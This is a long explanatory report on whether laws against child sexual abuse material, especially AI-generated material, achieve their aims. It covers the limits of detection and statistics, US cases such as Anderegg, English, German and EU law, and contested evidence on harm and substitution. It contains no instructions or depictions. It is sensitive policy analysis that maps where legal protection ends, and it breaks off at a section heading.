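# Do technology-focused laws on child sexual abuse material achieve their aims, and what else do they do?

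## The laws, their aims and how success is measured

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image, video or other depiction of the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a person under 18, though the exact legal definition varies by country. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law of England and Wales with that of the United States on both CSAM and its adult counterpart, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It notes that some definitions of CSAM do not require a real child, which matters more now that generative AI can produce realistic images on request. Legislatures have responded with new crimes, new duties for technology companies and proposals to scan private messages. Supporters present these laws as child protection, while critics doubt that they protect many children or object to their other effects. Most of the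 many statistics on this subject measure something other than children's safety.

### Three kinds of AI-generated material

AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI. It comes in three kinds. A wholly synthetic image depicts no real, identifiable child. An identifiable-child image shows a real child whom others can recognise, and is often made by putting an ordinary photograph through a nudification tool, a service or program that turns it into a fake nude or sexual image. An altered image of a known victim starts from an existing record of abuse. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds CSAM and has it removed, describes a survivor whom the analysts call Olivia. She was abused between the ages of three and eight, and the images her abuser took spread widely. She is now in her twenties, and offenders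 have trained AI models on those images and offered the models as free downloads.

These kinds overlap in practice. Developers of abusive models often train them on pictures of real victims, so an image in which nobody is recognisable may still derive from a real child's abuse. IWF analysts can sometimes tell that a picture is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. IWF's headline figures sort AI-generated material by realism and severity, so they don't show how much belongs to each kind. This makes a law's effect hard to judge, because a ban might do a lot about nudified photographs of schoolchildren but nothing about images of Olivia.

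### Five legal instruments and a chain of aims

Bans on content make it a crime to create, possess or distribute CSAM, and in a growing number of places they also cover material that was not recorded by a camera. Bans on tools cover nudification services and software built to generate CSAM. Reporting duties require companies that become aware of CSAM on their services to notify a clearing house or the police. Scanning powers allow messaging companies to search what their users send, and some proposals would require them to. Removal duties and liability rules require platforms to take material down and penalise those that fail to. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request.

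These laws have linked aims. They are meant to reduce how much CSAM people make, so that less of it circulates. They are also meant to help police catch more of those who make and share it, and through them find and protect more children. The last aim is that survivors no longer live with the knowledge that strangers are sharing pictures of their abuse.

Each measure affects different links. A ban on tools mainly affects the first, and it has credible theoretical support: Mai and colleagues point to research on situational crime prevention, which suggests that offending can fall when it takes more effort. Reporting duties help the police and, through them, the children. Removal duties most directly help survivors, whose need for them is well documented. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by IWF, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they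 constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised in this way.

One link can also fail while another succeeds. A platform can delete an image without anyone learning who the child is. Police can convict a man for holding copies of twenty-year-old pictures without getting any closer to finding a child who is in danger now. Success at one link is therefore weak evidence of success at the next, and much of the disagreement about these laws arises because people are looking at different links.

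### How companies detect material, and who receives it

Hash matching is the older of the two main detection methods. Software computes a digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of material that trained people have already confirmed as CSAM. Perceptual hashes also catch copies that look alike but are not identical. Hash matching is good at stopping known material from coming back, but it is of little use against new images, including those newly generated by AI. To find new material, companies use classifiers, which are machine-learning systems that estimate whether content is abusive. Classifiers miss some abuse and flag some innocent pictures, so a person needs to check what they flag.

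Both methods require access to the content. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it has no such access. The proposed workaround is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks content before encryption or after decryption. IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From* argues for one form of it, "upload prevention", which would block known CSAM before the app encrypts it.

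Two organisations produce most of the figures in this debate. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house to which platforms must by law report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it. Its annual totals count the reports companies send, not crimes. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a team of 17 analysts assesses each report by hand against UK law, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. When they confirm that material is illegal, they seek its removal, block access to it in the UK where they can, refer cases to police, and compute hashes of it for a list that technology companies use. They added 317,101 new images and videos to that list in 2025, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

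### What each measure can show

Reports are the most abundant measure but the least directly connected to what happens to children. IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 as showing or leading to CSAM. It acted on only 15% of the 153,485 outside reports, which came from the public, police, companies and other hotlines. Many of the rest, which a raw count would still include, concerned adult pornography, pages that were already empty when an analyst opened them, or addresses that had already been reported.

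Counts of confirmed images are a better measure, since a trained person has judged each image, but they have two weaknesses. First, the same picture of the same child can generate several successful removals. IWF's analysts describe forums that offenders fill with images through image-hosting sites; when the analysts get a collection removed, the offenders soon post it again through another host. Second, counting rules change. Safe Online's *Data collection* describes how IWF began to tag every child in an image individually, whereas its earlier method risked undercounting when an image showed several children. Without any new crime, the new method added 70,898 children to the 2024 figures, 11% of the total, and doubled the number of 14- and 15-year-olds.

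Arrests measure police work, rising when a force hires investigators or receives better leads and falling when it runs short of either, regardless of what offenders are doing. Convictions are more informative because a court has tested the evidence, but they come long after the offence and depend on what prosecutors choose to charge. Neither measures deterrence, because a law that deterred everyone and a law that nobody could enforce would both produce no cases. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions yet under the new laws against CSAM generators in England and Wales or the United States. That could be due to deterrence or to unenforceable laws, but the most likely explanation is that the laws are new.

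The number of children safeguarded is the measure closest to what the public thinks these laws are for, but agencies may count it differently. One may count only children it removed from an abuser, while another includes every child an officer advised. The figure also seldom shows which law or investigative lead helped protect the children.

Victimisation surveys ask a sample of people what has happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. They are the only measure on this list that does not change with the effort of police, platforms and hotlines. They still miss some cases, because some children will not disclose abuse to an interviewer and a child cannot report a fake image that she has never seen. Other surveys measure worry rather than victimisation. IWF cites a 2026 finding by the UK Safer Internet Centre that 60% of young people are worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate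 images of them. That worry is a harm in itself, but the figure does not show how often such images are made.

Children in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to ask IWF to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports are valuable because they come from the people the laws are meant to protect. However, the number of reports also depends on how many children have heard of the service, which IWF and its partners have been promoting, and it includes fakes made without AI.

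### A worked example: the 26,385% rise

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024, the increase would have been 13,142%, half as large, although the number of additional videos would have been almost the same. The absolute numbers are therefore more useful than the percentage, which is close to meaningless with a base this small.

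Other figures from the same two years look quite different. The counts below cover material realistic enough for UK law to treat it like a photograph. The 2024 totals come from IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and the 2025 count of still images comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 figure for stills is that year's total minus the 13 videos.

| AI-generated CSAM confirmed by IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
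|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | about −35% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |

Campaigners and sceptics could therefore use the same analysts' work from the same year to truthfully report either a 26,385% increase or a one-third fall in still images. AI-generated pictures made up only 1% of the 449,298 images that the IWF confirmed as CSAM in 2025.

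In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, IWF attributes its video count partly to where its analysts searched and what the public reported. It also mentions the release of several open-source video models in 2025 and analysts' impression that offenders had moved from still images to video. In the summary of its annual report, IWF (2026) warned that its findings "should not be interpreted as a measure of global prevalence".

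The fall in still images has at least two possible explanations: offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have stopped recognising some of the stills as AI-generated. The published data cannot distinguish between them. In its account of 2024, IWF said that staff recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested so, and that the true number could be higher. By 2025, an over-polished look was no longer a reliable sign that an image was AI-generated. If that trend continues, the count of AI images could drop while production rises, because analysts would mistake more of them for photographs.

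The newest figure, by contrast, shows an increase. IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, as bdnews24.com (2026) reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed...*. The size of the increase again depends heavily on the baseline. The pace nearly tripled compared with the average half-year of 2025, but rose by about 80% compared with that of 2024. The 2024 comparison is probably fairer, because 2025 was a low year for stills. An 80% rise is still large, and together with the thousands of videos it makes real growth in AI-generated CSAM the most plausible reading, though the size of that growth is much less certain.

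### Why counts rise, and what would count as proof

A count can rise for three reasons, which can operate at once: more people may be committing the crime, those looking for it may be searching harder or in better places, or new rules may require companies to report things they previously did not. IWF's history illustrates the second. Until 2014 it had no authority to search for CSAM proactively and relied on what others sent in. In 2025 its own searching produced 287,152 of the 311,610 reports it confirmed, or 92%. Most of what IWF now counts therefore results from a change in legal permission and years of analysts' work, and is not evidence that the change caused more abuse.

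A fall in reports is also ambiguous. If a messaging service adopts end-to-end encryption, reports from it will fall whether or not its users behave differently. IWF acknowledges that much AI-generated CSAM is on offline devices and in encrypted networks, where the hotline cannot see it. A law that drove offenders to such places would look like a success in the hotline's figures.

A sound evaluation would need three things that the published counts lack. The first is a baseline of several years of measurements, taken by the same method before the law took effect. The second is a comparison group, a similar place or population without the law, to show what would have happened anyway. The third is a measure of outcomes for children, such as the share who report victimisation in a repeated survey, or the time police take to find a child after the first image appears.

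Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 5% of teenagers in a country report that someone has made a fake sexual image of them, and that the share drops to 4% after a new ban. In a neighbouring country with no ban, it drops from 5% to 4.5% over the same period. The best estimate of the law's effect is then half a percentage point, since the other half-point of the drop would have happened without it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The method is especially important here because the technology changes so fast. If a ban took effect in the year when video models became freely available, a simple before-and-after comparison would show AI-generated CSAM rising sharply, even though the ban might have helped.

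Evaluators can compare places with different laws, since AI-generated CSAM is not illegal in every EU member state, as IWF notes, and US states differ over whether they ban the tools used to make it. But because these places share the internet, a law in one can affect children in another. If one country's ban closes a nudification service worldwide, children in the comparison country also benefit, and the evaluation will understate what the law achieved. If the ban leads offenders to target children in the comparison country instead, the evaluation will overstate it.

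Evidence that falls short of this standard is still useful. Counts of reports and removals can show that companies are complying, and a case in which a report led police to a child shows that such a law can work. Neither shows that a law has reduced abuse overall. If nobody has evaluated a law to this standard, its effect on children is unknown, and both its critics and its sponsors have reason to be cautious in their claims.

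## Criminal bans on AI-generated images

A ban on content can cover making an image, giving it to someone else and keeping it. English law punishes all three for any AI-generated abuse image that looks like a photograph. Under American law, criminal liability for a wholly synthetic image depends on whether the image is obscene and, since a court ruling of August 2026, whether the accused kept it at home.

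### How American law came to treat synthetic images differently

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech, including pictures, but not obscenity. Since *Miller v. California* (1973), prosecutors have had to show three things to establish that a work is obscene: that the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest (roughly, a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex); that it depicts sexual conduct specifically defined by law in a patently offensive way; and that as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reproduces the opinion at the centre of the current dispute, traces how the Supreme Court applied these principles to private homes and then to children.

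In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's Georgia conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his house. The Court said a state could regulate obscenity in public but had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch. Later decisions held that this right does not extend to buying obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines.

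In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Court held that states could ban photographs of real abuse whether or not they were obscene, because making them harms a child, circulating them adds to the harm, and selling them gives producers a reason to abuse more children. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to possession at home. Ohio could punish a man for keeping four such photographs because it was trying to protect victims and destroy a market, whereas Georgia in *Stanley* had been trying to protect the viewer's mind.

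Congress went further in 1996, banning any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated pictures made without any child. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Because the ban did not follow the obscenity test, the government had to rely on *Ferber*, but that case concerned children exploited in the production process, and virtual images involved no such children. The Court did not rule on a separate provision covering innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual, because the challengers had not contested it, but the justices remarked that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children".

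Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which has two provisions that matter for AI. The first, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, bans obscene depictions of minors, even if the minor does not exist. The second changed the definition of child pornography to include computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, but let most defendants avoid conviction by proving that no actual child was used to make the image. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may put that burden of proof on defendants.

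The resulting federal position looks like this:

| Type of image | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of real abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Edited or AI-generated image of an identifiable child | Crime, though making it solely for oneself falls outside the main production offence | Crime |
| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Crime | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
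| Wholly synthetic and not obscene | Protected | Protected |

### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram account to the CyberTipline. The user had apparently sent AI-generated abuse images to a minor and explained that he had made them with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. When the Justice Department announced his arrest, it accused him of creating thousands of realistic images of young children, and Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The constitutional question is less simple, because the government concedes that the images in the charges show no actual child and that it cannot link them to one.

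Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring obscene material to a minor under sixteen. He asked the trial judge to dismiss the production and possession charges under *Stanley*. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, the judge dismissed the possession charge but declined to extend *Stanley* to production, and the distribution and transfer charges also survived. The government appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge.

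On 25 August 2026 three judges of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) acknowledged that generative AI complicates the distinctions the Supreme Court had drawn, but an appeals court has to follow them. The judges therefore had to decide whether Anderegg's situation matched the one in *Stanley*, and if so, whether the exception that *Osborne* had made for real abuse images also covered synthetic ones.

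The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, which linked his possession to interstate commerce. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government had also conceded at oral argument that it would rely only on possession in the home for this charge. It also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material showing adults. The judges found no such limit in the decision, which was based on where the man kept the films rather than what they showed.

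To bring the case under *Osborne*, the government had to show that private possession of synthetic images endangers real children. It offered four reasons, and LAW.co's text of the opinion shows the judges matching each one to an argument that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002:

- Offenders may use the images to groom children. The Supreme Court had held that the government cannot ban speech because it makes some future crime more likely.
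- Viewing the images may make abuse seem normal. The 2002 decision required a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse than a tendency to encourage it.
- Banning synthetic images would shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court had found this implausible: if the two were interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing a child.
- Realistic fakes make it hard to prove that a real picture is real, and police waste time looking for children who do not exist. The 2002 answer was that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

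The government might have won with better evidence on the second point. The Supreme Court had left room for proof of a stronger connection, but the appeals judges compared the government's new brief with its brief in the earlier case and found the same arguments restated. They looked at some research themselves and called it inconclusive. They cited, for example, a US Sentencing Commission finding that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That figure covers only people who were caught and convicted, and it cannot show that the pictures caused the conduct.

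Evidence since 2002 has weakened the Supreme Court's reason for rejecting the government's argument about markets. Fakes can now pass for photographs, but they have not displaced real material and remain a tiny share of what the Internet Watch Foundation confirms as CSAM. An interviewee told NBC News that collectors "don't really differentiate" and want larger collections. If so, synthetic images add to the trade in real ones without replacing them. This does not prove that punishing private possession would protect anyone.

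### The concurrence and the prospect of an appeal

Judge Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for more guidance if a suitable case arises. He quoted Justice O'Connor, who warned in 2002 that advancing technology would soon make bans on material showing real children very hard to enforce. He also quoted Justice Thomas, who thought that if technology ever thwarted prosecutions in this way, the government might have a compelling reason to regulate a narrow category of otherwise lawful speech. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, technology may now have reached that point.

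He added an argument that the government had not made, that demand for synthetic images might raise demand for real ones as training material. Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset that developers used to train image generators. The argument would bring the case closer to *Osborne*, and it is probably the most promising route around the 2002 decision because it concerns real children. But someone who runs a finished model needs no new abuse images, so prosecutors would have to show that private use of such models creates demand for further training on real victims. That may be easier for models that offenders have built around one known child. Lee thought the record in *Anderegg* was too thin to settle the matter.

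According to Cockle Legal Briefs, a firm that prepares court filings, the losing side in a federal appeal has 90 days to petition the Supreme Court, and a justice can usually extend that by up to 60 days. Without an extension or a request for rehearing, the government's deadline was 23 November 2026. A full extension would move it to late January 2027. No petition or extension request was publicly known by early December.

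Even if the ruling stands, its practical effect is modest, because section 1466A also forbids producing such images, which includes generating them, and receiving them, which includes downloading them. The decision therefore helps a defendant most when police find synthetic images in his home and cannot prove how they got there. It is harder to say whether someone may produce such images at home purely for himself. The trial judge in *Anderegg* ruled that he may not, and the appeals court did not have to decide the question.

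Courts may read the word "home" literally. In *United States v. Yener*, which the National Association of Attorneys General also describes, a court accepted the *Anderegg* trial judge's reasoning in January 2026 but refused to dismiss the possession charge because investigators had found the defendant's AI-generated images outside his home, on a phone he was carrying in a diner and in a storage unit. On that view, a person has a constitutional right to keep such images on a phone at home but commits a federal crime by carrying the phone outside. The distinction follows from *Stanley*, but it has little to do with protecting children.

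### England, Germany and the European Union

The same possession charge would have been straightforward in England and Wales. The Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids making or distributing an indecent photograph of a child. Since a 1994 amendment, it has also covered a "pseudo-photograph", which is an image made by computer graphics or any other method that appears to be a photograph. If the dominant impression is that the person shown is under 18, the law treats that person as a child, whether or not the child exists. The image need only be indecent, which is a lower standard than obscenity. English courts count downloading as "making", which carries a maximum sentence of ten years, and simple possession is a separate offence.

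The "prohibited images" offence in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of images that don't look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons, and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Its conditions are stricter than those for images that look like photographs. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts. Together, the two Acts cover nearly all the sexual images of children that an image generator could produce, although Parliament passed both before such generators existed.

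German law treats sexual images of minors differently depending on how realistic they are and the age of the child shown. Under section 184b of the Criminal Code, as amended in 2024, distributing pornographic material that shows a child under 14 is a crime even if the material is plainly fictional. Possessing it is a crime only if it shows a real or realistic event, which includes photorealistic AI images. Section 184c, which covers material showing 14- to 17-year-olds, punishes possession only if the event really happened. Possessing a realistic synthetic image of a fictional ten-year-old is therefore an offence, but possessing a similar image of a fictional sixteen-year-old may not be. This gap does not stem from constitutional precedent, and the German parliament could close it by deleting a few words.

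The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children who do not exist. However, it lets member states exempt people who produce such images solely for their own private use, provided that they used no real abuse material and there is no risk of the images spreading. This option closely resembles the protection that Anderegg won, except that in Europe legislators chose it. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a revised directive that would bring AI-generated material and deepfakes more clearly within the definition. A committee voted on the revision in November 2026, but the full European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must still adopt it, after which each country would have to change its own criminal code. The revision's effect on wholly synthetic images depends largely on whether the final text keeps the private-use option.

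### State laws and known prosecutions

Most American states have moved quickly to pass laws on AI-generated CSAM. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) reports a count by the government relations firm MultiState, which found that 28 states had banned its creation by January 2026. The advocacy group Enough Abuse had listed 45 states in 2025, but its count also includes laws against computer-edited images.

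Whether these statutes survive a challenge depends partly on whether they require the material to be obscene. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* explains that many states amended existing laws to apply whether or not a real child was involved. Such a law conflicts with the 2002 decision if it has no obscenity requirement. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* reported in 2024 that California's bill had one, but still objected to the bill, citing *Stanley*. *Anderegg* has since shown that the objection was sound, because an obscenity requirement can save a ban on distribution but not a ban on keeping the material at home.

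Wisconsin may provide an early test. Ramirez (2026) reported in *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* that Waukesha County prosecutors had charged an Illinois man with three counts of possession under the state's new law on virtual images, and that his lawyers had raised constitutional objections. Wisconsin is in the Seventh Circuit, but state courts do not have to follow a federal appeals court's reading of the Constitution. They could disagree with *Anderegg*, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

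Known prosecutions are few. NBC News identified 36 state and federal cases in 22 states over three years that were related to AI-generated CSAM or mentioned it. The true number must be higher, since journalists won't have found every case. But cases that only mention AI images may rest on other evidence, so 36 is not a count of people charged over such images. There is no published national total of convictions. English court statistics put photographs and pseudo-photographs in the same category, so they can't be used to count AI cases.

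The CyberTipline received roughly 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Many of those reports do not concern an AI-generated image, so comparing them with those 36 cases does not show that the law is failing. Google, for example, reported more than 600 instances in 2024 in which people had uploaded apparent CSAM to its AI products as part of a prompt. Those users may well have committed a crime, but prosecuting them would not require a new law.

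### Which cases fell outside the older laws?

Campaigners for new bans often say that existing law has a gap. Childlight, a research institute that studies child sexual exploitation, judged US federal law "relatively robust" in a 2025 report but said it had a gap for material showing purely fictitious children. Testing such a claim means looking for real cases that prosecutors could not charge under the older laws.

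Federal cases of this kind are hard to find. In June 2026 a jury in Springfield, Missouri, deliberated for about 50 minutes before convicting a man who had received images of real abuse and had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse (Justice Department, 2026). The charges, receiving child pornography and producing obscene images, did not require a new AI statute. Federal prosecutors have even used section 1466A over a hand-drawn cartoon, as Hall and Carpenter's (2026) petition to the Supreme Court in *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America* shows. In *Anderegg*, three of the four charges are still proceeding. English courts have also convicted without an AI statute. In October 2024 Bolton Crown Court sentenced a man to 18 years for offences that included using AI-assisted software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images.

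State law provides better examples. In the summer of 2025 a man in Maine used AI to manipulate images of children, and Davis presents the case as proof of a loophole. Federal law already covered the images if the children were identifiable. But federal prosecutors cannot take every case, and local police usually work with state prosecutors, so the gap in state law still mattered to families in Maine. Ohio also had no law against such images in October 2025, according to a post by Oswalt (2025) at Ohio State University's law school. State bans on AI images of identifiable children are therefore useful, and they face much less constitutional risk than bans on wholly synthetic images.

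Federal law has a smaller gap for people who edit a real child's picture and keep the result to themselves. They can be charged with possessing the image, but with producing it only if they meant to distribute it. The ENFORCE Act, a bill before Congress, would remove that condition and bring penalties for AI offenders into line with those for other CSAM offenders, according to *The ENFORCE Act*, a summary by Thorn, a non-profit that supports the bill. The bill would mainly change how severely courts can punish people they can already convict.

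That leaves wholly synthetic images kept at home, and wholly synthetic images that are not obscene. American prosecutors cannot bring charges over either, at least where courts follow *Anderegg*. Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can change that, so a new possession offence passed by Congress or a state legislature probably would not close the gap.

Several commentators want the Court to act. PACT (2026), a child-protection group, called the 2002 decision "dial-up-era jurisprudence" in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. It argues that a synthetic image is never wholly separate from real people, because the model that produced it was trained on existing pictures. Lyons (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that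 the arrival of such material at scale at least justifies reconsidering the Court's reasons. His colleague Calvert (2026) also wants the justices to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

The best argument for these bans is that if every defendant can say his pictures are synthetic, some people who hold recordings of real abuse will go free. The 2003 provision on "indistinguishable" images partly addresses this problem by making the defendant prove that no child was involved. A Supreme Court decision upholding that rule would help prosecutors considerably without making it a crime to possess an image that harmed nobody. The drawback is that someone who downloaded a synthetic picture may be unable to prove where it came from.

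Civil libertarians worry that a broader rule would catch other material too. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, cites *Free Speech Coalition* as a warning against wording so broad that the government could censor material which only seems to show abuse. Another objection, which goes back to *Stanley*, is that if no child took part and nobody else sees the picture, the state is punishing a person for what he looks at and thinks about alone. Supporters of a ban reply that such pictures may lead people to abuse children or help them to do it. The 2002 decision would allow the government to try again if good evidence showed that, but the government brought no new evidence when it had the chance in *Anderegg*.

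The constitutional line is also of little use to platforms, whose reports start most cases. Pfefferkorn predicted in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that platforms would report synthetic and real images alike, although prosecutors and courts have to tell them apart. A moderator cannot tell from an image whether the child exists, whether a jury in Wisconsin would find the image obscene, or whether the user keeps a copy at home. Police and prosecutors have to work that out later, and until they do, the report sits in the same queue as reports about children who are in danger now.

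## Whether such bans deter offenders and protect children

A ban on AI-generated CSAM protects children only if the images contribute to harm and the ban either leads fewer people to make, share or view them or helps police find abusers. There is good evidence that images of real children contribute to harm, but the evidence is much weaker for images of children who do not exist. Several randomised experiments have studied deterrence, but they tested on-screen warnings rather than laws.

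### How the images may harm children

A child whose face appears in a fake sexual image suffers the most direct harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even when the picture is entirely synthetic. It also cites a Thorn survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. This suggests that the practice is no longer rare, though the share of children who make such images may be lower than one in ten, because a whole school may hear about a single boy.

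Survivors of recorded abuse face a different problem, because AI models can produce new images of them. In December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 abusive models on one forum, some of which could reproduce the likenesses of known victims, child actors and young athletes. Hash lists do not recognise the new images, so these may spread even when platforms block a survivor's old ones. Nobody yet knows whether this causes a distinct kind of trauma. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the known effects of circulating abuse images, such as shame and post-traumatic stress, are almost certain to persist.

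Offenders also use fakes against children directly. Someone can threaten to publish a fake nude of a girl unless she sends money or real pictures. Thorn and NCMEC found threats of this kind in 11% of the financial extortion reports in which they could identify the tactics. The threat works because other people would recognise her, so a picture of a child who does not exist would be of little use. An adult can still use such a picture for grooming, by showing it to a child to make abuse seem normal. Prosecutors can charge the adult for showing it without a ban on possession, as they did in *Anderegg*.

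Realistic fakes also take up police time. An investigator who sees a picture of an unknown child has to find out whether the child is real, and companies do not always state in their reports whether an image is AI-generated. The delay can leave a real child in danger for longer. Ó Ciardha and colleagues do not estimate how many hours police lose this way. A ban would reduce the loss only if it reduced the number of fakes in circulation. If people ignored the ban, the same investigators would have more cases.

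The most contested claim is that viewing such images makes people more likely to commit a contact offence (a sexual offence involving physical contact with a victim). IWF states flatly that AI-generated material increases this risk. Its analysts also put 65% of the AI-generated videos they found in 2025 in Category A, the most extreme class, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. That is good evidence that offenders use AI to make more extreme material, but not evidence of how the material affects viewers. Ó Ciardha and colleagues more cautiously call normalisation a risk, and they concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between believing that such images harm nobody and going on to offend.

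| Route to harm | Images of identifiable children | Wholly synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a child's likeness | Yes | No |
| Revictimisation of survivors | Yes, if the image shows a survivor | Only through the model's training data |
| Extortion | Yes | Rarely, because nobody would recognise the child |
| Grooming | Yes | Yes, if an adult shows them to a child |
| Normalisation | Possible but unproven | Possible but unproven |
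| Lost police time | Yes | Yes |

A man who generates wholly synthetic images and shows them to nobody is not using them to groom or extort anyone, and police find them only if they search his devices. If the developers trained the model on recordings of abuse, they wronged the victims, but it is hard to say how much one more image adds to that wrong. The case for punishing him therefore depends almost entirely on whether viewing the images changes what he does to children.

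### Could synthetic images replace real abuse?

Some people have suggested that the change might be for the better. Moen and Sterri considered this as a philosophical question in 2018, before modern image generators existed. They reasoned that making and using such material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and that some people might use it instead of committing an offence.

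People could in principle view synthetic images instead of recordings of real abuse, or instead of abusing a child themselves. There is little sign that they are replacing the recordings with synthetic images. AI-generated images remain a tiny share of confirmed CSAM, and collectors appear to want both real and synthetic material.

Most of the evidence on whether access to images prevents contact offences comes from countries that legalised pornography. The Danish researcher Berl Kutchinsky compared official records from before and after legalisation in Denmark, Sweden, West Germany and the United States, and found that reported rapes and other sex crimes fell or stayed roughly level. Later research found that sex crime in Japan fell as pornography became more available. In both Denmark and Japan, child sexual abuse was less common in the years when people could freely obtain sexual images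 of children than when they were restricted.

The Czech Republic went through the most abrupt change. The communist government banned all pornography, but after it fell in late 1989, pornography was easy to buy, and possessing CSAM was legal for almost two decades. Interior ministry records allow a comparison of roughly 15 years before the change with 18 years after it, ending in 2007. Reports of child sexual abuse fell sharply right after the change, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Reported rapes rose briefly and then returned to their earlier range of about 500 to 750 a year, although the country had more men of working age. Reports of murder, assault and robbery rose over the same period, so the fall in child abuse reports was not simply part of a general drop in crime or in reporting.

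This evidence is interesting, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis. Reports of child abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, when all pornography was illegal, and nobody knows why. The revolution changed the police, the economy and family life at the same time as access to pornography. The peaks of the 1990s seem to reflect a government campaign against child prostitution, which suggests that police effort affects the figures. Researchers had magazine sales and internet connections as rough measures of pornography's availability, but no measure of how much CSAM people viewed. They also had no comparison country and could not break the reports down by the age of victims or offenders. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that natural experiments of this kind are difficult to interpret.

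The records are evidence against a large effect in the opposite direction. If easy access to abuse images quickly turned many viewers into abusers, reports should have risen and stayed high in at least some of these countries. But the material in circulation then showed real children, so any benefit would have depended on their abuse. Access to that material also differed from access to a tool that makes whatever its user asks for.

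Ó Ciardha and colleagues press this last point, arguing that a clinic that supplies a substitute drug can measure the dose and supervise the patient, whereas people use image generators in private, in unlimited amounts, and can ask for more extreme material whenever they tire of what they have. The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. They leave open that carefully controlled synthetic material, built without pictures of real children, might help some people avoid offending. They also consider it an extraordinary claim that AI-generated CSAM is harmless, and say it needs extraordinary evidence. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants to supply such material, but a government also needs evidence if it wants to imprison people for keeping it.

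### How often image offenders also abuse children

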